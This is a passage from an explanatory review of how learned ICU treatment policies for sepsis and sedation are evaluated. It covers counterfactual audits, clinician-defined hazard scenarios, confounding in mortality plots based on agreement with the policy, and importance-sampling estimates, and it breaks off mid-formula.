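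Researchers have run similar tests on models that predict risk. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested whether models that predict death in hospital respond when a patient's condition becomes critical. According to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025), some of the models failed to recognise about 66 per cent of the injuries that could lead to death. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes the opposite test, which makes patients healthier. For example, if mean arterial pressure is below 65, the test sets it to 75, and if oxygen saturation is below 92 per cent, the test sets it to 95 per cent. The score is the share of checks in which the predicted risk falls, as it should.

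### Three audits of two sepsis policies

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, by Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao (2026), applies this approach to treatment. Ren and Liao trained two transformers on MIMIC-III to recommend exact doses of fluid and vasopressor, using 44 measurements from up to six four-hour blocks. One, MedDT, imitates clinicians, and its inputs include the doses given in earlier blocks and the reward still to come in the stay. The other, HCT-RL, learns by offline reinforcement learning and doesn't receive earlier doses.

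MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. The mean squared error between its doses and the clinicians' was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Its estimated value was also slightly higher, at 65.29 against 63.43, using fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates from records how well a policy would have done. MedDT's inputs include earlier doses, which probably explains some of its closer match to clinicians.

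Ren and Liao then ran three tests, which they call counterfactual clinical audits. They based the expected responses on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, the main international guidelines for treating sepsis.

The first audit tests whether a policy reacts to something it should ignore. Ren and Liao added random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and left blood pressure and the other measurements unchanged. The sensitivity score is

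S = average of ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖

where s is the recorded patient, s′ is the altered one, and the double bars stand for the size of the change in the pair of doses. Lower is better.

In the second audit, they set lactate to the same level in every block of a patient's data and repeated this for 15 levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above it. At each level ℓ they calculated the average treatment intensity,

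A(ℓ) = average of √(F² + V²)

where F and V are the recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor. The result is the rank correlation between the 15 lactate levels and the 15 averages. It is +1 if intensity rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, so Ren and Liao expect a positive value.

The third audit lowers blood pressure in ten steps, in two ways. In scenario A, only the pressure changes. In scenario B, heart rate and lactate rise as the pressure falls, as they would in a patient whose circulation is failing. Ren and Liao fitted a straight line to the vasopressor doses in each scenario and compared the slopes:

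Δ = |β_B| − |β_A|

The measure Δ is called *scissor divergence*. A positive Δ means that the dose changes faster with pressure when the patient is also deteriorating in other ways.

HCT-RL passed all three audits and MedDT failed all three. Ren and Liao also ran the first and third audits on MIMIC-IV without retraining the models.

| Audit | Database | MedDT (imitation) | HCT-RL (reinforcement learning) |
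|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to creatinine noise, mean of five training runs | MIMIC-III | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| | MIMIC-IV | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Rank correlation of treatment intensity with lactate | MIMIC-III | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Scissor divergence | MIMIC-III | about 0 | positive |
| | MIMIC-IV | −0.12 to 0 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

The lactate result is the most worrying. As lactate rose, HCT-RL's average treatment intensity increased by about 10 per cent, while MedDT's fell by about 15 per cent at moderate to high levels and recovered only partly at the most extreme ones. MedDT matched clinicians far more closely, yet it recommended less treatment for patients whose data suggested worse shock. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT also recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a high heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

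### How far to trust the audits

A measure of treatment intensity that combines two drugs can fall when the dose of one rises. If a policy changes its scaled doses from 0.8 of fluid and 0.3 of vasopressor to 0.6 and 0.5, intensity falls by 9 per cent while the vasopressor dose rises by two-thirds. This change would be sensible for some patients. The paper's abstract describes MedDT as reducing vasopressors as lactate rises, but the lactate audit measured only the combined intensity. Separate curves for the two drugs would show which one fell.

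Changing lactate alone also creates unlikely patients. A patient whose lactate has been five standard deviations above average for a day would rarely have a normal heart rate and good urine output. Very low values may be impossible. If lactate had a mean of 2.5 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 2, two standard deviations below the mean would be −1.5, unless the researchers had first converted the values to logarithms. Policies can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and this may not matter for real patients. MedDT's problem is harder to dismiss because its intensity fell at moderate to high lactate levels, which do occur.

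The creatinine audit assumes that a good policy should not respond to creatinine. This is debatable, because failing kidneys are a reason to be careful with fluids and a good policy might take them into account. A policy that gave every patient the same dose would get a perfect score. Ren and Liao write that MedDT's sensitivity increased on MIMIC-IV, from 0.058 to 0.10, but these figures come from single training runs. Over five runs, MedDT's average barely changed, and the gap between it and HCT-RL widened because HCT-RL became less sensitive.

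The formula for scissor divergence ignores the direction of the slopes, so a policy that lowered the vasopressor as pressure fell, and lowered it faster in sicker patients, would also get a positive value. Ren and Liao guard against this by plotting the difference in dose at each step. However, scenario B begins with heart rate and lactate half a standard deviation below the mean, so at the first step its patients should look slightly healthier than those in scenario A. A policy responding to deterioration would be expected to give them no more vasopressor at that step. HCT-RL gave them more at every step, including the first, so its pass may not be due entirely to recognising deterioration.

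The lactate and scissor results come from one training run of each model, which limits how widely they apply. Ren and Liao acknowledge that the variation between runs needs more study. MIMIC-IV is also a weak external test, because it covers the same hospital as MIMIC-III and some of the same years. Ren and Liao designed HCT-RL to avoid the fault that the lactate audit is meant to detect, so an independent group should repeat the comparison with tests that the designers haven't seen.

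### Did the model copy comfort care?

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's response to lactate to what they call *toxic mimicry*. When doctors and families decide that further treatment would not help a dying patient, staff stop vasopressors and focus on comfort. Many of these patients have very high lactate, so the record shows doses falling while lactate is high. A model that imitates the record may learn to reduce treatment in patients whom doctors would still be trying to save.

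An example shows how this could happen. Suppose that at moderate lactate the average treatment intensity is 1.0. At high lactate, doctors raise it to 1.1 in 77 of 100 blocks, and the other 23 blocks belong to patients receiving comfort care, whose treatment intensity is zero. The average at high lactate is therefore 0.85. A model that learned this average would recommend 15 per cent less treatment at high lactate than at moderate lactate, even though doctors gave more to every patient who was not receiving comfort care.

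The explanation is plausible for MIMIC-III. Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019), in *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, studied 6,436 patients in that database who died within 30 days of entering intensive care. Fewer than 1 per cent died after failed resuscitation, which suggested to them that the vast majority died because curative treatment ended. Filling gaps in the data by carrying the last value forward could add to the effect. Staff usually stop taking blood once comfort care begins, so this method can pair one high lactate with several time blocks of no treatment.

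But Ren and Liao inferred the cause from the pattern and didn't test it. There are reasons to doubt that comfort care accounts for all of it:

- Ren and Liao follow the AI Clinician's data pipeline, which excludes patients who received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the data window and died within 24 hours. If they kept that rule, it removed many of the clearest cases. Some would remain, such as patients who never received a vasopressor.
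- Comfort care may be too rare. In the example, 23 per cent of high-lactate blocks had to be comfort care to produce a 15 per cent fall. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, found comfort-care orders within 24 hours in only 878 of 136,236 admissions in the eICU database, or 0.6 per cent. The share would be higher among patients with sepsis and high lactate, and later in the stay, but nobody can tell how much higher without counting.
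- MedDT receives earlier doses. When a researcher raises lactate and leaves those doses low, the inputs describe a patient whose doctors saw a high lactate for hours and chose not to respond. The model may have learned that such doctors usually continue as before.
- MedDT also receives the reward still to come, which depends on how the stay will end. Patients who survive despite a high lactate may have been less ill in other ways and needed less treatment. A model could learn to associate high lactate and survival with lower doses even if no patient had received comfort care.

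Ren and Liao attribute HCT-RL's better behaviour partly to weights meant to reduce the influence of comfort care. But each weight is one divided by the estimated probability of the clinician's action, within limits, so unusual actions count more. If stopping a vasopressor is unusual for patients with a high lactate, the weighting increases the influence of those cases. The weights may therefore not have helped HCT-RL pass.

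### An experiment that would settle the cause

Many of the records have labels that distinguish comfort care from other reductions in treatment, although Ren and Liao write that they have none. reprodICU's *CODE STATUS*, a guide to extracting ICU data, lists where MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU store timestamped entries such as "Comfort measures only". *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* uses MIMIC-IV to find when resuscitation orders changed for patients with a type of brain haemorrhage.

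Researchers could therefore train MedDT on three versions of the data, using the same settings and at least ten training runs for each. The first would contain every block. The second would leave out everything from 12 hours before a comfort-care entry onward, because staff may reduce treatment before anyone records the decision. The third would leave out the same number of blocks, with similar lactate levels, from patients who remained under full treatment. If the fall in treatment disappeared only in the second version, comfort care would be the cause. If it remained in all three, Ren and Liao's explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

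The researchers should repeat each version without the earlier doses and without the future reward, to find out how much those inputs contribute. They could also add artificial withdrawals to the second version, in 5, 10 and 20 per cent of high-lactate blocks. If the fall returned and grew with the number of withdrawals, this would confirm that the model copies them. They should measure fluids and vasopressors separately throughout.

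Even with complete labels, the problem would vary between hospitals. Among 162 units with at least 100 admissions, Nyambod and colleagues found that the share of admissions with orders limiting treatment ranged from 0 to 27.5 per cent. After adjustment for differences between their patients, units in the highest fifth still recorded such orders 2.89 times as often as those in the lowest. If imitation does copy comfort care, the size of the error will depend on which hospitals supplied the data.

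### Hazards defined by clinicians

The altered-patient tests depend on knowing whether a dose should go up or down. Another approach counts how often a policy makes decisions that doctors consider dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a safety engineering method that links each hazard to a requirement that developers can test.

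The hazards were giving too little or too much of either drug. The team used expert opinion and published research to turn them into four scenarios with numerical limits. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Decision points with that condition | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
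|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D. More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

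Each scenario combines a patient's condition with a treatment choice, so researchers can check it directly against the record. Other papers define hazards by the patient's condition alone. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, penalizes high blood pressure, raised lactate, low urine output and low oxygen. Researchers can't count such hazards for a new policy without predicting how patients would have responded to its doses. Adding up the penalties also lets one danger offset another. In that benchmark, a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a mean arterial pressure of 95 each add one point, so a policy that exchanges one for the other appears equally safe.

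The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of blood pressure limits, because there is no agreed definition of low or high pressure. They treated decisions from the same patient as independent in their significance test, which overstates the certainty of the differences.

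Clinicians made the "unsafe" choice in more than half of the cases in scenarios A and C, which suggests that many of them were not mistakes. In scenario A they made it more often when patients had low lactate and little organ failure, perhaps because they accepted low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but acknowledges that some dying patients remained in the data. A policy that makes fewer of these choices could therefore be safer, or it could be treating patients who don't need it.

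### What retraining changed

The team then retrained the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of the four scenarios. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

| | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −12% |

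The clinicians' counts for the separate scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

Retraining helped, but the policy still made 88 per cent as many unsafe decisions as the clinicians. If the cohort was the same size as the original 17,083 admissions, the policy made more than one unsafe decision per admission on average. On the AI Clinician's reward scale, the 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the policy still makes an unsafe choice if it estimates that the choice will improve survival by more than that. Grouping patients into states may add to the problem, because a patient with a blood pressure of 52 may share a state, and therefore a dose, with patients whose pressure is 60.

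The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues expected a fall, because the new reward includes penalties that the old one lacked. They conclude that safety improved without substantially impairing performance, but comparing the two values can't establish this because they are based on different rewards. A better comparison would estimate survival alone under both policies.

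The four scenarios also leave out some well-known dangers. Critics were concerned that the AI Clinician gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed to uncertainty about when to start these drugs, and accepted that the model could have learned some incorrect decisions. Scenario B would not detect vasopressors given at normal pressure, because it covers only the highest doses in patients with high pressure. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) notes that sudden changes in vasopressor dose can also cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Policies that consider only the patient's current state may recommend many such changes. The scenarios assess one decision at a time, so they can't detect a dose that jumps up and down between blocks. The team that designed the scenarios names rapid fluids in patients with heart failure as a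 hazard to add.

### A procedure for testing a policy

1. *List the hazards with the people who treat the patients.* Doctors, nurses and pharmacists should describe decisions they would stop at once, and researchers should turn each one into a condition, a dose and a time limit. The list should include sudden changes and harmful sequences of doses, as well as known exceptions such as brain injury or comfort care.

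2. *Write the altered-patient tests.* Each test needs a feature to change, a realistic range and an expected direction for each drug. Features that change together in real patients should also change together in at least one version of the test. Researchers should compare the altered patients with recorded ones and report separately on any that resemble nobody in the data. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) makes a similar separation between clinical limits, such as an oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent, and a check for treatments that are too rare in the data for the model's predictions to be reliable.

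3. *Set the pass limits before running anything.* For some hazards, such as stopping a vasopressor in deep shock, the limit might be zero. For others it could be the clinicians' own rate, after reviewers have removed justified cases. Researchers should also decide in advance how much a dose may move in the wrong direction before it counts as a failure.

4. *Report the worst cases as well as the average.* Suppose that raising lactate increases the recommended vasopressor by 0.02 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 950 patients and reduces it by 0.20 in the other 50. The average rises by 0.009, so the policy would pass a test based on averages. A count of patients whose dose fell would reveal the 50, and clinicians could then read their records and look for what they have in common.

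5. *Count patients, and state what a zero means.* If a policy makes no unsafe choice in 300 patients at risk, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent margin. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients. For rare hazards, researchers will have to build additional test patients, but the results will then describe only the cases they thought of.

6. *Keep some tests hidden from the developers.* Festor and colleagues penalised the same four scenarios that they used to measure improvement. Retraining can reduce those errors without affecting similar ones just outside the limits, such as leaving a pressure of 57 untreated. New patients and unseen hazards would show whether the improvement extends further.

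### What a pass leaves unproved

These tests mainly address the risk of rare catastrophic recommendations, and even for that risk, passing shows only that the policy avoided the listed hazards. Other studies, such as bedside simulations, are still needed to find out whether staff would notice the remaining errors and refuse to act on them.

Tests of direction are also a poor check on whether the dose is right. If a policy passed Ren and Liao's lactate and scissor audits, doubling all its doses would leave the rank correlation unchanged and double its scissor divergence, so the policy would appear even better. This matters for HCT-RL because the imitation part of its training counts errors on active doses 21 times as heavily as errors on doses near zero. If clinicians gave no vasopressor in 85 of 100 similar cases and 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute in the other 15, a policy trained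 by ordinary imitation would recommend the average, 0.03. With the extra weight, and ignoring the rest of the training, it would recommend about 0.16. A limit on the dose could catch such an error, but the three audits don't include one.

Neither study measured whether patients would do better. Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they labelled safe and unsafe. Ren and Liao point to VASST, a trial in which all patients with septic shock received vasopressors in line with guideline targets, but their outcomes on different drugs varied. Ren and Liao regard a failed audit as a reason not to use a policy, and would still require a prospective study of any policy that passes.

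## Comparing deaths between patients whose treatment did and did not match the policy

Papers on learned treatment policies often report that patients died less often when their doctors happened to choose what the policy would have advised. Unlike an action-matching score, this comparison includes outcomes, but it is not enough to show that the policy helps patients, because doctors match a policy more often in some patients than in others. If those patients were less ill to begin with, fewer of them would have died whatever dose they received.

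### How researchers draw the plot

Researchers usually support the claim with a plot. They run the policy on each past patient's data, subtract the advised dose from the dose the patient received in each time block, and average the differences over the stay. They then group patients with similar averages and plot the share of each group that died. At zero, the doses patients received matched the advised doses on average. If mortality is lowest there and rises on both sides, in a U or V shape, giving more or less than the advised dose appears dangerous.

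Komorowski and colleagues drew this plot for the AI Clinician using 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, from a Philips database that they had not used for training. Doctors gave doses very close to the advised ones 58 per cent of the time for vasopressors and 36 per cent of the time for fluids. Hospital mortality was lowest in patients whose average doses were nearest to the advice, and the researchers reported that it rose as doses of either drug went further above or below it. When vasopressor doses differed from the advice, doctors had given less than advised in 75 per cent of cases.

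Others stated the finding more strongly when they repeated it. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, added the claim that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, states that mortality was lower "when prescribers followed the AI Clinician's suggestions". But the doctors treated these patients between 2003 and 2016 and never saw the policy's advice, so they could not have followed it.

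Zheng and colleagues drew a similar plot for their policy for giving oxygen to patients with COVID-19. Estimated seven-day mortality was 1.7 per cent where the policy and the physicians differed least, compared with 7.94 per cent under the physicians' care overall.

### Lower mortality with a drug that does nothing

Suppose 1,000 patients receive either a low or a high dose of a drug, and the dose has no effect on survival. Five per cent of the 800 mild cases die, as do 50 per cent of the 200 severe cases. A policy advises the low dose for everyone. Clinicians tend to give sicker patients the high dose, so they choose the low dose in 90 per cent of mild cases but only 20 per cent of severe ones.

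| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treatment matched | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| Severe, treatment matched | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| **All matched** | **760** | **56** | **7.4%** |
| Mild, treatment did not match | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Severe, treatment did not match | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| **All unmatched** | **240** | **84** | **35%** |

Patients whose treatment did not match the policy died nearly five times as often as those whose treatment did, although a different dose would not have saved any of them. The gap arises because 95 per cent of the matched patients were mildly ill, while two-thirds of the unmatched patients were severely ill.

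The comparison can even make a harmful policy look beneficial. Suppose mortality in severe cases is 60 per cent with the low dose and 47.5 per cent with the high dose. Mortality is still much lower among matched patients (7.9 per cent) than among unmatched ones (33.3 per cent), but giving every patient the low dose, as the policy advises, would raise deaths from 140 to 160.

Some researchers instead measure how often a policy agrees with the care that survivors received. *medR* (2026) uses this measure but warns that a robust patient may survive poor treatment. In the original example, where the drug does nothing, the low-dose policy agrees with the care of 82 per cent of survivors and only 40 per cent of those who died.

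### The same curve for policies nobody would use

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed that this happens with real patients. They trained a sepsis policy on MIMIC-III, using four-hour blocks and 25 actions, as the AI Clinician did, and its plots had the expected U shape for both drugs. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment produced the same U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, the results for all three policies were indistinguishable.

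The policy of never treating always advises a dose of zero, so a patient's distance from the advice is the dose that patient received. The curve therefore shows only that patients on higher doses died more often, which would happen if doctors gave the highest doses to the sickest patients.

The learned policy's curve looks similar because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so levels based on quartiles put most advised doses close to zero. On the AI Clinician's grid, for example, the second and third fluid levels end at 50 and 180 ml, while the horizontal axis of its plot runs from −1,200 to +1,200 ml. Advising either level instead of no fluid barely moves a patient along the axis. A policy's curve therefore nearly matches the curve for no treatment, except where the policy advises the top level.

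Levels of equal width would reduce this problem, but they would put nearly all patients in the lowest few and leave very little data on the most severely ill. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding the plots and asking clinicians to examine the policy instead. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. They had submitted that paper two months before the critique appeared, and the published version kept the plot.

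### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised the same objection to the AI Clinician itself. They argued that a patient who received 800 ml more fluid than the policy advised may have been sicker from the start, and that the plot does not account for other differences, such as how promptly patients received antibiotics. They also found that the curves differed between databases. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than advised, but in the Philips data the same shortfall seemed to make no difference to mortality.

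In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the MIMIC-III curve came from only 3,417 test patients, so it was noisier. They added that doctors don't know whether giving less fluid is harmful in sepsis, and cited a trial whose results tended to favour restricting it. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that patients did worse whenever their fluid dose differed from the recommended one.

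They also conceded a flaw in the plot. It averages differences over a stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as having matched the policy. They drew a second version that added up the absolute differences, and it looked different. This version is also flawed, because the total will tend to be larger in patients who need high doses for a long time, and they are usually the sickest.

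#### Patients who needed no vasopressor

Jeter and colleagues concluded that nearly two-thirds of the patients did not need the AI Clinician because they never received a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues made the good counterargument that this conclusion assumes the doctors' choices were correct, when starting the drug earlier or in more patients might be better.

Their presence still affects the plot. In the Philips data, patients received a vasopressor 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given one 30 per cent of the time. If these figures cover the same time blocks, the policy and the doctors must have agreed on giving none at least 53 per cent of the time (100 − 17 − 30). That is about nine-tenths of the 58 per cent in which their vasopressor doses matched, so most of the matches came from times when doctors saw no need for the drug.

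The two groups also disagreed about a policy of never giving either drug. In most of the 500 models in the original paper, this policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' care, which Jeter and colleagues took as a sign of a flaw in the model or the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues explained that importance weighting, the evaluation method, estimates the value of the no-drug policy only from patients who received neither drug, and these patients were the healthiest. They argued that this could not have raised the AI Clinician's estimated value, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

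Their explanation of the no-drug result is convincing, and *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) likewise warns that never treating can look good unless the analysis accounts for severity and other illnesses. But a policy can match healthier patients more often without avoiding drugs altogether, so the higher average vasopressor dose doesn't rule out a smaller bias of the same kind.

#### The attempt to reproduce the policy

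The weakest part of the critique is its substitute for the AI Clinician, which Jeter and colleagues built while waiting for the code they had requested in October 2018. They used hourly blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for several hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model and that one unusual patient was weak evidence. That patient's doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

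Komorowski and colleagues defended their policy's safety by pointing out that it was restricted to treatments doctors chose fairly often. This restriction ensures that some patients' treatment matched the policy, but it doesn't make those patients comparable with the unmatched ones. The policy in the worked example would easily meet such a requirement, since 20 per cent of severe patients received the low dose it advised.

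### Two sedation policies with opposite results

A policy's average agreement with doctors doesn't determine whether patients whose treatment matched it die more or less often. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on 47,144 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV. Both set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. They trained policy A to reduce only reported pain, and policy B to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on deaths. Training also penalised both policies for departing from the recorded doses.

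To score a stay, they divided each difference between the dose given and the dose the policy advised by the largest recorded dose of that drug, averaged the results over all drugs and hours, and subtracted the average from one. High scores are easy to reach on this scale. If the largest recorded dose is 100 units, a patient who received 5 units when the policy advised none scores 0.95 for that drug. Both policies had high average scores.

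In the test patients, the rank correlation between agreement and death was +0.119 for policy A and −0.316 for policy B. Patients whose treatment was closer to policy A died somewhat more often, while those whose treatment was closer to policy B died less often.

These correlations don't show that policy B would reduce deaths or that policy A would increase them. Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference to patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of those illnesses rose, policy A recommended more opioid and less propofol, a sedative, while policy B recommended less opioid and more propofol, which took it further from what doctors gave. Such patients are more likely to die whichever drug they receive. If doctors' treatment matches policy B less often in these patients, agreement with policy B will be associated with lower mortality even if the choice of drug has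 no effect on survival.

The worked example can produce opposite results in the same way. If the policy were to give everyone high doses, mortality would be 35 per cent among matched patients and 7.4 per cent among unmatched ones. These figures are the reverse of those for the low-dose policy, even though the drug has no effect.

Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list one limitation as confounding by indication, which arises when doctors choose a treatment because of how ill the patient is. They still suggest that rewarding survival could be critical for safer policies. There is a good argument for this even without the correlations, because training on pain alone does not penalize a dose that relieves pain but endangers the patient.

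### What adjusting for severity repairs

The false benefit in the worked example disappears if researchers compare only patients of equal severity, because mortality is 5 per cent in mild cases and 50 per cent in severe ones whether or not treatment matched the policy. Researchers can make this comparison by plotting each level of severity separately or by including severity in a regression.

*medDreamer* (2025) plots mortality against the difference between the policy's doses and the doctors' doses, with patients grouped by SOFA, a score of organ failure. Mortality was lowest where the doses matched in every group except the sickest, and the paper suggests this exception may be due to poor current care for those patients. But the policy never advised more vasopressor than doctors gave to the sickest patients, so the vasopressor plot for that group could not show mortality when doctors gave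 less than the policy advised.

Adjustment can't remove differences that the record doesn't capture. Suppose the 200 severe patients in the example consist of 100 with a 30 per cent risk of death and 100 with a 70 per cent risk. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but nothing in the record distinguishes them. If doctors give the low dose to 35 of the first group and five of the second, mortality among severe patients is 35 per cent when treatment matched the policy and 54 per cent when it didn't, even though the dose still has no effect. An adjusted odds ratio, like the one researchers reported for a policy on when to start vasopressin, can contain the same error.

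Studies of placebo pills show that such hidden differences can be large. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* examined women in the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme that included trials of hormone therapy. Women who took their placebo more regularly had fewer heart attacks and strokes and lower mortality. More than 800 recorded risk factors did not account for the difference. ICU databases record far less about how patients lived before admission.

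Murray and Hernán (2018) are more optimistic. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, they reanalyse an older heart-drug trial known for a similar survival gap among patients on placebo, and argue that valid adjustment is possible there. Adjustment may not work in other trials, because it depends on whether researchers measured the factors that affect both adherence and survival.

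Severity also changes during a stay, partly because of treatment. If researchers adjust only for severity at admission, they miss the later deterioration that led doctors to raise a dose. But if they put later severity into an ordinary regression, they may remove part of the treatment's effect. For example, a patient's lactate may be lower at noon because of the dose at 08:00.

### Choosing a useless policy for the test

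A quick way to check a mortality plot is to redraw it for a policy known to be useless. Some recent papers include such a control. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that sets calories, protein and water for tube-fed ICU patients. Departure from its advice was independently associated with higher mortality, but departure from a random policy was not. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also used regressions to evaluate sepsis policies. It linked its policy to more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock, but the policy's mortality results were only comparable to those of policies trained directly on outcomes.

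A random policy can be too weak a control. The table shows what four policies would achieve in the original worked example, where the dose has no effect.

| Policy | Mortality if matched | Mortality if unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose for everyone | 7.4% | 35.0% |
| High dose for everyone | 35.0% | 7.4% |
| Clinicians' usual choice (low for mild, high for severe) | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| Dose chosen by coin toss | 14.0% | 14.0% |

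The coin toss matches half of the mild patients and half of the severe ones, so death rates are the same whether or not treatment matched it. A researcher who used it as the only control might conclude that the low-dose policy's advantage was real. The same could have happened with DeepEN. Random advice did produce a U in the plots by Gottesman and colleagues, probably because most of the dose levels it chose from were small. Very large doses, which often went to the sickest patients, were therefore usually far from the advised dose.

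A policy of never treating is a better control when sicker patients receive more of a drug. A behaviour-cloned policy, which imitates clinicians' usual decisions, is a stricter control still. Patients whose care departs from usual practice often have an unusual problem that the record may omit, so they may die more often even though the clone offers no improvement on usual practice. This control matters for policies such as DeepEN, which is trained to stay near usual practice. If the clone's plot looks the same as the learned policy's, the learned policy's apparent success may come from patients with uncomplicated illness who received ordinary care.

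Researchers can run the test without new data by replacing the advised doses with those of the useless policy and redrawing the plot with the same patients, grouping and adjustment. If the curves are similar, the original plot is no evidence of benefit. If the learned policy's curve is clearly steeper, the policy may be better, or doctors' matches with it may be more concentrated among less ill patients. In the table, giving everyone the low dose appears far more beneficial than the clinicians' usual choice, yet 140 patients would die under either policy.

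## Estimating from records what the policy would have achieved

Patients whose treatment happened to match a policy often differ from other patients, so their death rate doesn't show what the policy would have achieved for everyone. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to correct for this. It uses stays recorded under the clinician policy to estimate the average outcome the same patients would have had under another policy. Researchers can weight the recorded stays, predict outcomes with a model, or combine the two.

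### What every estimate assumes

All of these methods need three things to be true.

- *The record contains every shared cause of treatment and outcome.* Comfort care, described earlier, is often an exception. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* cites evidence that the share of ICU deaths involving withdrawal of life support varies from 0 to 84 per cent. If the record doesn't mark the decision to stop treatment, the low dose looks like the cause of death.
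- *Clinicians sometimes took each action the policy recommends*, in patients like those for whom it recommends it. Otherwise the record has no outcomes to learn from.
- *The timing is right.* Each row must pair what staff knew before a decision with what they did next.

Researchers can check timing against the original events and count how often clinicians took each action, but they can't confirm from the record alone that it contains every factor that affected both treatment and outcome.

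### Weighting the stays

In the earlier example of a drug with no effect, a policy recommended the low dose for all 1,000 patients. Mortality was 7.4 per cent among matched patients, those to whom clinicians also gave the low dose, but it would have been 14 per cent if everyone had received that dose, the same as the actual rate across all patients. The matched group had lower mortality because clinicians gave the low dose to 90 per cent of mild cases but only 20 per cent of severe ones. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each matched patient by one divided by the probability of receiving the low dose, so each matched severe patient counts as five.

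| | Matched patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 720 | 36 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 800 | 40 |
| Severe | 40 | 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 760 | 56 | | 1,000 | 140 |

The estimate of 14 per cent is correct. The same calculation would also reveal the harm in the version of the policy where 60 per cent of severe patients die on the low dose. The 40 matched severe patients would then include 24 deaths, and the weighted total of deaths would be 160.

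For a stay with several decisions, the weight is a product:

w = Π π(a | s) / π_c(a | s)

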